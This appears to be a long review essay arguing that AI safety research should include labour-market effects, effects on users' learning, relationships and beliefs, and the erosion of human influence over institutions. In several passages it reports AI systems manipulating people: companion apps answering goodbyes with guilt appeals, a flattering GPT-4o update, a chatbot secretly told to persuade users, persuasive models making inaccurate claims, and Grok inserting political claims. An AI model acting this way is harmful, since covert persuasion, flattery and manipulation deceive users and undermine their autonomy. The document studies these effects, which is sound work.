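In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, which sets out nine "grand challenges", including growth, innovation, income distribution, safety and the transition to an economy with much more capable AI. The agenda treats safety as a topic within economics, whereas Hazra and colleagues want safety research to include the study of work.

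In May, Anthropic (2026) published more specific questions for its in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute, including what makes a firm adopt AI and what happens afterwards. If three people can do what once took 300, industries might break up into many tiny companies. But AI might also make it easier to centralise knowledge, which would favour firms even larger than today's, with more reason to monitor their workers.

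Another question is how people will learn a profession if models do the entry-level work. Paralegals and junior analysts do routine work partly because it teaches them the job. A law firm that gives this work to a model saves money now, but if many firms do the same, every firm may be short of experienced lawyers in fifteen years. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because a lawyer it trains at its own expense can leave for a competitor.

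Anthropic also asks whether anyone could slow the spread of AI one sector at a time. Central banks influence inflation by changing interest rates, and Anthropic asks whether the AI industry, together with government, could have similar "dials", and whether using them would benefit the public. It doesn't say what a dial would be, but one might be a limit on how much accounting work developers let their models accept each month. One company couldn't do this alone, because its customers would go elsewhere, and freely downloadable models would weaken even an industry-wide limit. Dials would also require better measurement first, because nobody has a figure for how far AI has reduced hiring in accounting that is comparable to the regular inflation figures that help central banks decide when to act.

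### Usage data, exposure scores and payrolls

The Anthropic Economic Index is a good example of usage data. Anthropic matches conversations with its model, Claude, to tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Claude also classifies the conversations as "automative", meaning the user hands the task over, or "augmentative", meaning the user and the model work on it together. The index shows what people do with AI but not why they do it, so a student practising bookkeeping can look just like a bookkeeper. It also doesn't show what employers decide as a result, and it covers only one company's customers.

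Exposure scores estimate what AI *could* do. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the O*NET tasks. In the version that many later studies use, a task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half if this would need extra software built around the model. An occupation with ten equally important tasks would score (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5 if a model alone could halve the time for three of them and another four would need extra software. By this kind of measure, about 19% of American workers have at least half of their tasks exposed.

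Scores like these help a government decide which jobs to look at. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes a ranking of jobs by exposure to AI, produced by economists at HEC Paris and France's central bank. Women hold 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs in France but 49.5% of all jobs, and accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top the ranking. But a high score doesn't mean that jobs will disappear. If AI makes bookkeepers twice as fast and their customers want twice as much bookkeeping, employment stays the same.

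Payroll comparisons show what happened to employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that several prominent studies score each occupation by its exposure to AI or its use of AI, then compare employment changes in more and less exposed occupations. They use the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened in the more exposed ones without AI. This is a strong assumption, because programmers and cooks differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

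### How to read a 19% gap

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 work in other jobs. A few years later there are 97 in exposed jobs and 120 in the others. The relative gap is

1 − 97/120 = 0.19, or 19%.

Only 3% of the exposed jobs have disappeared. The exposed group has 23 fewer jobs than if it had kept pace, but 20 of those were never created. The gap would also be 19% if exposed jobs fell from 100 to 81 while the others stayed at 100, but then all 19 missing jobs would be real losses. Readers can't tell these situations apart from a headline that reports only the gap.

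The gap can also widen because people choose different jobs. Suppose exposed jobs and other jobs would each have employed 100 young people, but ten people take other jobs instead of exposed ones. Employment in exposed jobs is then 90, which is 18% below the 110 in other jobs, although total employment is unchanged. A reader therefore needs to know how employment changed in each group and in total.

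### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known comparison uses records from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It ranked occupations by Eloundou's exposure score and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is coincidentally 19% again (1 − 0.89/1.10), but here about half of it comes from jobs that disappeared. Total employment in this age group fell by 1.9%, while employment in every older age group grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed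 jobs. But a graduate who becomes a care assistant because nobody would hire them as a programmer isn't recorded as having switched.

There was no sign of mass displacement. Employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap, which counts against explanations such as a slump in software that should also hurt 45-year-olds. Young workers lost ground because firms hired fewer of them. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

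This doesn't fit very well with the second premise of Hazra and colleagues, that automation would displace less skilled workers. Many of the exposed jobs are graduate jobs, and inexperienced workers are the ones falling behind in them.

Anthropic's usage data provide a clue about the cause. Employment among young workers fell in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude, with no similar pattern where they mostly work alongside it. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower when an occupation's automation score was one standard deviation higher. This association shrank steadily with age.

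The main reason for doubt is education. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Each row adjusts for a different rival explanation.

| Adjusted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
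| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All of these | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference, but adjusting for education cuts the estimate by about half or more. With all the adjustments, the 95% confidence interval for the firms present since 2018 runs from about −19 to +3, so the data are compatible with a large effect and with none. Young graduates may be having a few bad years for reasons other than AI. But if AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which somewhat favours the AI explanation.

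Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already argued in January that blaming AI for the decline was flawed. Their study is one of several that found more and less exposed occupations diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this but reply that exposed jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline isn't just a return to normal. They also acknowledge that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

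The headline figures from three successive versions of this study, 13%, 16% and 19%, overstate how fast the gap has grown, because only the first two are adjusted for changes at each firm. Without that adjustment, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The three economists say in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

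### Fewer openings in France, a different answer in Canada

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Generative AI*, which the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI could more easily perform or assist with. The analysis covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

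Contract terminations fell too, and firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment, so the 75,000 figure doesn't mean that many more people are out of work each year. Suppose ten people leave and ten join an office of 100 each year. If those numbers both drop to seven, hiring falls by 30% and the office still has 100 people. Existing staff are then more secure, but there are three fewer openings a year for newcomers.

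Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and linked it to remote work, on the grounds that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. The American estimates barely change when adjusted for remote work, so it probably isn't the whole explanation in the United States.

Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion in November, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen clearly more in exposed jobs. A general slump could still hide a small AI effect.

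An earlier Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. It could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. Economists at the Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk rose in highly exposed jobs, and they traced the rise mainly to difficulty finding work, with little change in layoffs or resignations relative to other jobs. But they measured the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

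American, French and Canadian researchers have all found that trouble in jobs exposed to AI shows up first in hiring, but they agree much less about whether AI is the reason.

### Where the money goes

Hiring figures don't measure who receives the money that firms save. Suppose a firm has sales of €10 million, wages of €6 million and no other costs. If AI lets it produce the same output with €5 million in wages, and its prices don't change, workers' share of its income falls from 60% to 50% and the owners gain €1 million. If competition forces the firm to sell that output for €9 million, customers gain the €1 million instead.

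French evidence suggests that customers will gain little soon. Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce jobs over the next three years, but not to lower their selling prices significantly. If they are right, most of the gain will go to shareholders, the remaining staff and the companies that sell AI. But firms may be wrong about prices, because each may underestimate how much its competitors will cut theirs.

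Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), writing for the French statistical office Insee, found that employment in computer programming had turned downwards over two years in both France and the United States, while the industry's value added was rising. Young entrants appeared to bear most of the decline. Economic growth usually involves industries producing more with fewer people, so it would be odd to treat this only as a harm. Researchers studying distribution would ask whether the programmers who remain earn more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little adjustment in base pay, but their measure leaves out bonuses and shares, where gains for senior staff might well appear first.

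### What developers know that statisticians don't

Central banks, universities and statistical offices produced nearly all of this evidence, and none of them needed access to an unreleased model. Someone who wants to keep frontier AI research narrow can reasonably ask what its researchers would add to this work.

Usage data is the best way to tell whether a firm gave its junior work to AI or simply stopped growing, because payroll records alone can't distinguish the two. The most direct American evidence about how AI affects junior work relied on conversation data held by Anthropic. The company now promises to release more detailed data more often, along with a monthly survey of how people see AI affecting their work.

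Anthropic also hopes to provide "an early warning signal" of disruption, and says it can already see software engineering changing radically. Its record of giving such warnings is short. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index's March 2025 release to help explain a decline that had begun well before then, which is useful but isn't a forecast. A better test would rank occupations by usage today and check in two years whether the ranking predicted hiring. Anthropic's own engineers are also an unusual sample, because few firms adopt AI as eagerly as AI companies do.

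This supports publishing usage data more than it supports developers doing the economics themselves. After Anthropic published the index, Stanford economists could combine it with payroll records that no AI company holds.

### From a test score to a hiring decision

Payroll data show what employers decided once models could do some junior work, and which workers those decisions affected. A model's score on an accounting test does not show that firms might treat a 24-year-old accountant very differently from a 45-year-old one.

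These methods can't identify which model was responsible, because firms adjust their hiring over months and may use several models at once. They are also little help in predicting what a much more capable model would do. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) goes further, concluding in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the record is short and adoption by firms is still modest.

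More years of data won't entirely solve this. AI can replace some workers while making others more productive and raising demand for labour generally. A comparison between occupations misses any benefit they share. If AI raised employment by 5% in every occupation, the gap between exposed and other jobs would stay the same.

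## The case for studying effects on users, beliefs and skills

Researchers can see in payroll records that a firm has stopped hiring juniors, but they usually have no records to check for whether a person has stopped calling friends or forgotten how to subtract fractions. To find out whether AI contributed to changes like these, they have to follow people who use a model and compare them with similar people who don't, or who use a different model.

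### One answer and a hundred evenings

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that most AI evaluation does not measure how systems affect the people who use them. They call a model's immediate output, such as an accurate or abusive answer, a first-order effect. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of people using the system, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. Evaluators mostly rely on benchmarks, and most benchmarks for generative AI grade one answer to one question at a time. Because nobody acts on the answers, these tests can measure only first-order effects.

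Suppose a student who has just moved to a new city tells a chatbot that they are dreading a party. The chatbot replies that it's fine to stay in, and offers to talk. A reviewer would rightly pass that answer, because one quiet evening does no harm. But the student keeps coming back each night, and by spring has had a hundred pleasant conversations with the chatbot and made no friends. A reviewer who read all hundred answers could still find each one acceptable on its own.

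The full transcript wouldn't prove that the chatbot harmed anyone, since some shy students would have spent the winter indoors anyway. Schwartz and colleagues therefore want field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks. Researchers would assign people to conditions at random and record what they did as well as what the model wrote. Schwartz and colleagues admit that such tests have a reputation for being slow and expensive. Their position paper reports no trial of its own, so the case for accepting the delay and expense depends on what other researchers' trials have found.

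### Company and dependence

The trial closest to the student's situation is a joint project of OpenAI and MIT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about eleven a day each. The researchers varied whether people typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to a more engaging one, and whether they discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the outcomes the team registered in advance: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

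The assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots for longer. The trial only compared different ways of using a chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have felt without one.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users saw less of other people. A year is long enough for friendships to lapse, but the study is observational. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots altogether. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, which helps only if their model of who drops out is about right.

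What a chatbot replaces also matters. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, studied 183 people, some of whom chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks while the rest played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Daily use alone is therefore poor evidence of harm, though AI companions could still be more harmful, because people rarely give up friends for word games. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests that choice matters too. A trial that assigns people to a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to its effects on people who seek one out.

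Dependence is worth studying even if a month of conversation has no measurable effect on the average adult, because most people who worry about it are worried about a minority of users. Suppose 2% of users become seriously dependent, each rising by a full point on a five-point scale, and the other 98% don't change. The average would rise by 0.02 points, far too little to detect with about 330 people in each group, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial. In a service with 100 million users, that 2% would be two million people. Nobody has shown that a group that large exists, but a trial that finds no average effect can't rule it out. To find out, researchers would need much larger samples or participants who were already vulnerable.

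Developers can't watch every model for a year before releasing it, but they can use slow studies to decide which quick tests to run. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five responded to users' goodbyes with guilt appeals and similar tactics, which kept people talking longer. A tester can check a model for these tactics by saying goodbye to it several hundred times in an afternoon. Testers could also check for flattery over long conversations, which OpenAI's evaluations missed in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o began affirming unhealthy behaviour in some users. To measure slower effects, a developer could give a new version to a small random share of consenting users first and compare them with everyone else after a month.

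### Practising with help, then without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on learning, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. During practice, one group had only their books and notes. A second group had "GPT Base", an ordinary chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but came with correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

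The table shows marks out of 100, which come from adding each estimated effect to the average of the group without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. The 17% is a drop of only 5.4 marks, because most students did badly in the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and made no detectable difference to exam marks. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had. A user survey would therefore have missed the drop in exam marks.

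The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues concluded that students did poorly on the exam mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch, although GPT-4 got the answer right only about half the time. If so, a more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem, and might tempt students to rely on it more. The students took the exam at the end of the same session, so the study doesn't show how the chatbot affected what they knew a year later.

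Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used a newer model and gave it the solutions to prevent wrong answers. American adults recruited online practised fractions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. Much of that gap may have come from excluding people who solved too few practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because AI could help weaker participants solve enough problems to stay in the study.

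A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, fixed this by testing everyone before practice began. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title implies. People who had used AI skipped 10% of the final problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The losses were concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. People who asked for hints did about as well as those without AI, but they had chosen to work that way and may have been more motivated to begin with.

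### When the average effect is good

Several newer trials have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found that AI improved learning, in a much broader trial. In a British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students saw them and approved the vast majority unedited. According to the paper, measuring longer-term learning would require keeping each student on one kind of support, ideally for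 several months.

These results weaken any claim that AI makes students worse at learning in general. They are also a reason to do more research, since a school that banned chatbots because of the Turkish study alone might lose a real benefit. Averages can also hide differences between students. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Suppose 70 out of 100 students use a chatbot as a tutor and gain five marks, while the other 30 let it do the work and lose five. The average would be a gain of two marks, even though 30 students did worse.

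Before release, a developer could have volunteers practise with a candidate model, take it away, and test them a week later. This would measure how well people do without the model, which no benchmark does. The Turkish results suggest the developer could also act on the findings by changing the model's instructions, because GPT Base and GPT Tutor were the same model with different instructions. However, teachers had written solutions and notes for every problem GPT Tutor covered, so this would be harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which has to handle any homework users bring.

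### Nine minutes of argument, or eight weeks of hints

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. In the treatment groups, the model was told to persuade people of a particular position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

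A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with a group who had no such conversation. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence increased the shift to 10.6 points. Among participants contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Extra training had a larger effect. The researchers took a small, freely downloadable model and used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to choose the most promising of several draft replies. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Testing only the newest and largest models would therefore miss some very persuasive ones. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method,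 about 30% of the model's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Later studies have extended the finding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real petitions and found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion.

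All of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubted that many people would do so unprompted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that doubt with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and let people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

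Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open argument moved it by 0.36. If people had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hints would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open argument by about 21.

The hints were rare. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to help things along. But rarity isn't the whole explanation. Being in the treatment group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on people who actually heard one:

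0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets apparently has a much weaker effect than a sustained argument.

In this study, the danger looked smaller when people were followed for longer, which is useful to know for companies that disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks. A one-point shift could still decide a close election, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so we can't tell from the study whether votes shifted at all. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and a more determined company might persuade more people, but it would also risk losing customers. Even with these mild hints, people rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

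A useful test of persuasion risk must measure both how much a persuasive conversation changes people's views and how often such conversations happen. Evaluators can measure the first before release, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, but they need field experiments or usage data for the second. Neither measurement would cover changes a company makes later. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send chatbots the same prompts over time and check whether the answers have become more political.

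### Measuring opinions without marking them

People who suspect that AI safety is a cover for policing opinion can easily criticize research on beliefs. The two persuasion studies are less open to this criticism because they measured how far people's views moved, not whether people ended up with the correct views. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against basic income to its supporters and for it to its opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues used a politically balanced set of issues. A conservative and a socialist can both object to a chatbot that secretly moves voters in either direction.

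Staying neutral about accuracy is harder, because someone has to decide which claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, then compared some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The ratings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.84, but this won't reassure people who distrust fact-checkers. A cautious public body could publish only the results on how much models change people's views, but it would then have to omit one of the more worrying findings, that the most persuasive models tend to be less accurate.

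### When everyone asks the same model

Anthropic asks what happens to a population's beliefs when a large share of it consults the same few models, which none of these trials could show. The company also wants ways to measure how shared use of AI changes writing style and problem-solving.

Suppose 1,000 people each seek advice on the same question, and every adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, about 100 people get bad advice. If all 1,000 consult one model that gives everyone the same answer, then nine times in ten nobody gets bad advice, and one time in ten everybody does. The average is 100 people in both cases, but the spread is very different. If N is the number of people, p the chance of an error and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance of the number misled is

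N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, the square root of this variance, is about 9 people when errors are independent and 300 when everyone shares one adviser. Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors raises it from 9 to 95.

This matters because people correct one another. Someone who gets bad advice in the first case can ask around and will mostly hear from people who know better, but in the second case, when the model is wrong, everyone else has been misled too. Juries and peer review also rely on different people making different mistakes. Shared models could still be an improvement overall. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time, the average number of people misled would fall from 100 to 20, and society would have to decide whether fewer mistakes were worth the risk of everyone making the same one.

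A trial that follows individual users would report a 10% error rate in both cases and notice no difference.

### What to randomise instead of individuals

Random assignment works when one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. This often isn't true of beliefs, because people talk to each other. Suppose half the adults in a town get a chatbot that makes them 10 points more favourable to a new bypass. They discuss it with the other half, who become 6 points more favourable. Comparing the two halves would show an effect of 4 points, although the users moved by 10. If conversation passed on the whole effect, the measured effect would be zero, even though everyone had become 10 points more favourable.

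Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole groups. Bastani and colleagues assigned classrooms, so students with AI and students without it weren't sitting side by side. This makes the effective sample smaller, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results. The square bracket in the formula above is the factor by which it shrinks. If each class has 20 students and we suppose a correlation of 0.1 between classmates, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 1,000 students provide about as much information as 345 unrelated ones. Assigning towns shrinks the effective sample even more, since there are fewer towns than classrooms and each has far more people.

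Other designs directly measure how an effect spreads. Researchers could offer a chatbot to nobody in some towns, a quarter of adults in others and three-quarters in the rest, then compare people across towns who never received it. If their opinions shift more where more of their neighbours have the chatbot, the difference is an estimate of how much the chatbot's influence spreads by word of mouth. A company already planning to introduce a feature could release it town by town in random order.

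Researchers could also study shared reliance in a laboratory, provided they treat each group as a single case. They could form 200 groups of ten, give everyone in half the groups the same model, give the members of the other groups a mixture of models, and have each group agree on answers to difficult questions. They would then compare how often a whole group is wrong in each half.

When researchers can't assign who uses AI, they have to rely on records. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed aggregated logs from a commercial maths platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned. Four of its authors work for the company that owns the platform. Logs can cover far more students than most trials, but researchers have to rule out other changes over the same period as causes. Comparisons between regions or platforms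 have another weakness. People everywhere read much of the same news, some of it written with the same models, so AI may also affect the comparison group.

None of these designs would show how shared reliance affects a whole country, because there is no identical country to compare it with. Schwartz and colleagues concede that their own proposal has a similar limit, because even tests with thousands of people don't automatically support conclusions about democracy or culture.

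Before releasing a model, developers could test whether it makes the same mistakes as the models people use now. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions would both be wrong on 1% if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 8%, someone who checks one model's mistake against the other will usually get a second wrong answer. The test would take little extra work because developers already have the benchmark results they need.

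## The case for studying institutions and the concentration of power

A pupil who has relied on a chatbot for a year can stop using it and practise, but a benefits office that has replaced its caseworkers with AI can't go back so easily, because the people who knew how to decide a claim have left. Some researchers worry that people could lose control of whole governments and economies in much the same way, without anyone having planned it.

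### Why governments need people

Much of the time, governments, markets and cultures give people roughly what they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this is partly because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it needs most citizens to obey the law without compulsion.

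Even dictatorships need many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff watching a country of 16 million. Two years later a coup in Moscow failed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

AI could make institutions less dependent on people. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, a government loses little money by letting its schools decline. If software monitors phone calls and drones patrol the streets, there are fewer officers who could refuse an order. This could happen without anyone intending it, as each firm or ministry adopts AI because it costs less than staff or because a rival already has it. It also doesn't require a model to disobey or a person to misuse one, as most accounts of AI catastrophe do.

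The nearest precedent Kulveit and colleagues offer is the "rentier state", whose government lives on oil or other outside income and can therefore ignore its citizens more. Norway is an exception. It was a settled democracy before it found oil and still is one, which is some evidence that strong institutions can outlast the government's needs that helped create them. But Norway still depends on its people to staff its army, hospitals and ministries, so its example doesn't show what happens when all of these needs shrink together.

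Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one only moves the problem. If wages collapsed, for example, voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would then rely on the government for their income while the government relied less and less on them.

The change could also be hard to notice. In the milder version, rapid growth hides people's loss of influence, because they keep getting richer even as their share of income falls towards zero. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

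### Would people fight back in time?

The claim most open to doubt is that people would fail to stop a gradual catastrophe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that researchers who describe such a catastrophe consider only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

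Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of job protection and social security, may absorb the shock better than the United States. Serious conflict could break out before AI can replace most people, because people act on what they expect to happen. Researchers who look only for slow decline would then be unprepared for a sudden political crisis.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and regulation, so the charge that they ignore resistance is a little unfair. They expect AI-equipped police to contain protest and international competition to weaken regulation, since a country that holds back may lose power to one that doesn't. Jedlička's own historical evidence is also mixed. The machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

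What matters most is whether people's ability to push back shrinks along with their influence. A toy model makes the disagreement clearer. Let x be the share of today's influence that people still have, and suppose they lose a fraction d of it each year. If they win back a fixed fraction r of whatever they have lost, the yearly change is

−d × x + r × (1 − x)

With d at 10% and r at 5%, influence falls at first but settles at a third of its present level. If winning influence back itself takes influence, the yearly change is instead

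−d × x + k × x × (1 − x)

With k also at 5%, people lose more than they recover every year, and x falls toward zero. To keep anything, they would need k to be above 10%, and a k of 20% would leave them with half.

Strikes probably resemble the second case, because a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. Votes may be closer to the first. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments are very careful not to upset them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that governments still need the pensioners' children as workers and soldiers, and may not want to anger those children. Political scientists could look for evidence by comparing how governments treat groups with many votes but little economic leverage, before AI changes everyone's leverage at once.

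### Slow damage and sudden seizure

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another slow route to disaster besides gradual disempowerment. It contrasts a sudden, "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, the idea Hazra and colleagues drew on in their argument about jobs. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change works in a similar way, since no single tonne of carbon dioxide does noticeable damage.

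Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories design pathogens with AI, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it fragile.

The idea is easiest to see as a product:

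chance of collapse = chance of a shock × chance of failing to recover from it

Suppose a major shock has a 10% chance of arriving each year. If a healthy society fails to recover from one such shock in 1,000, its yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 10,000. If a weakened society fails to recover from one in 20, its chance is 1 in 200, which is fifty times higher even though shocks are no more common. Someone who cares only about catastrophe therefore has a reason to study courts and elections, if AI does weaken them and weak ones do make recovery less likely.

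Kasirzadeh doesn't establish either point with data, and leaves open how to find the level at which accumulated damage becomes critical. Without such a level, almost any bad news about AI could count as support for the hypothesis. A government that watched for a growing number of crises might notice Kasirzadeh's slow route, but could miss the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which crime falls and the economy booms.

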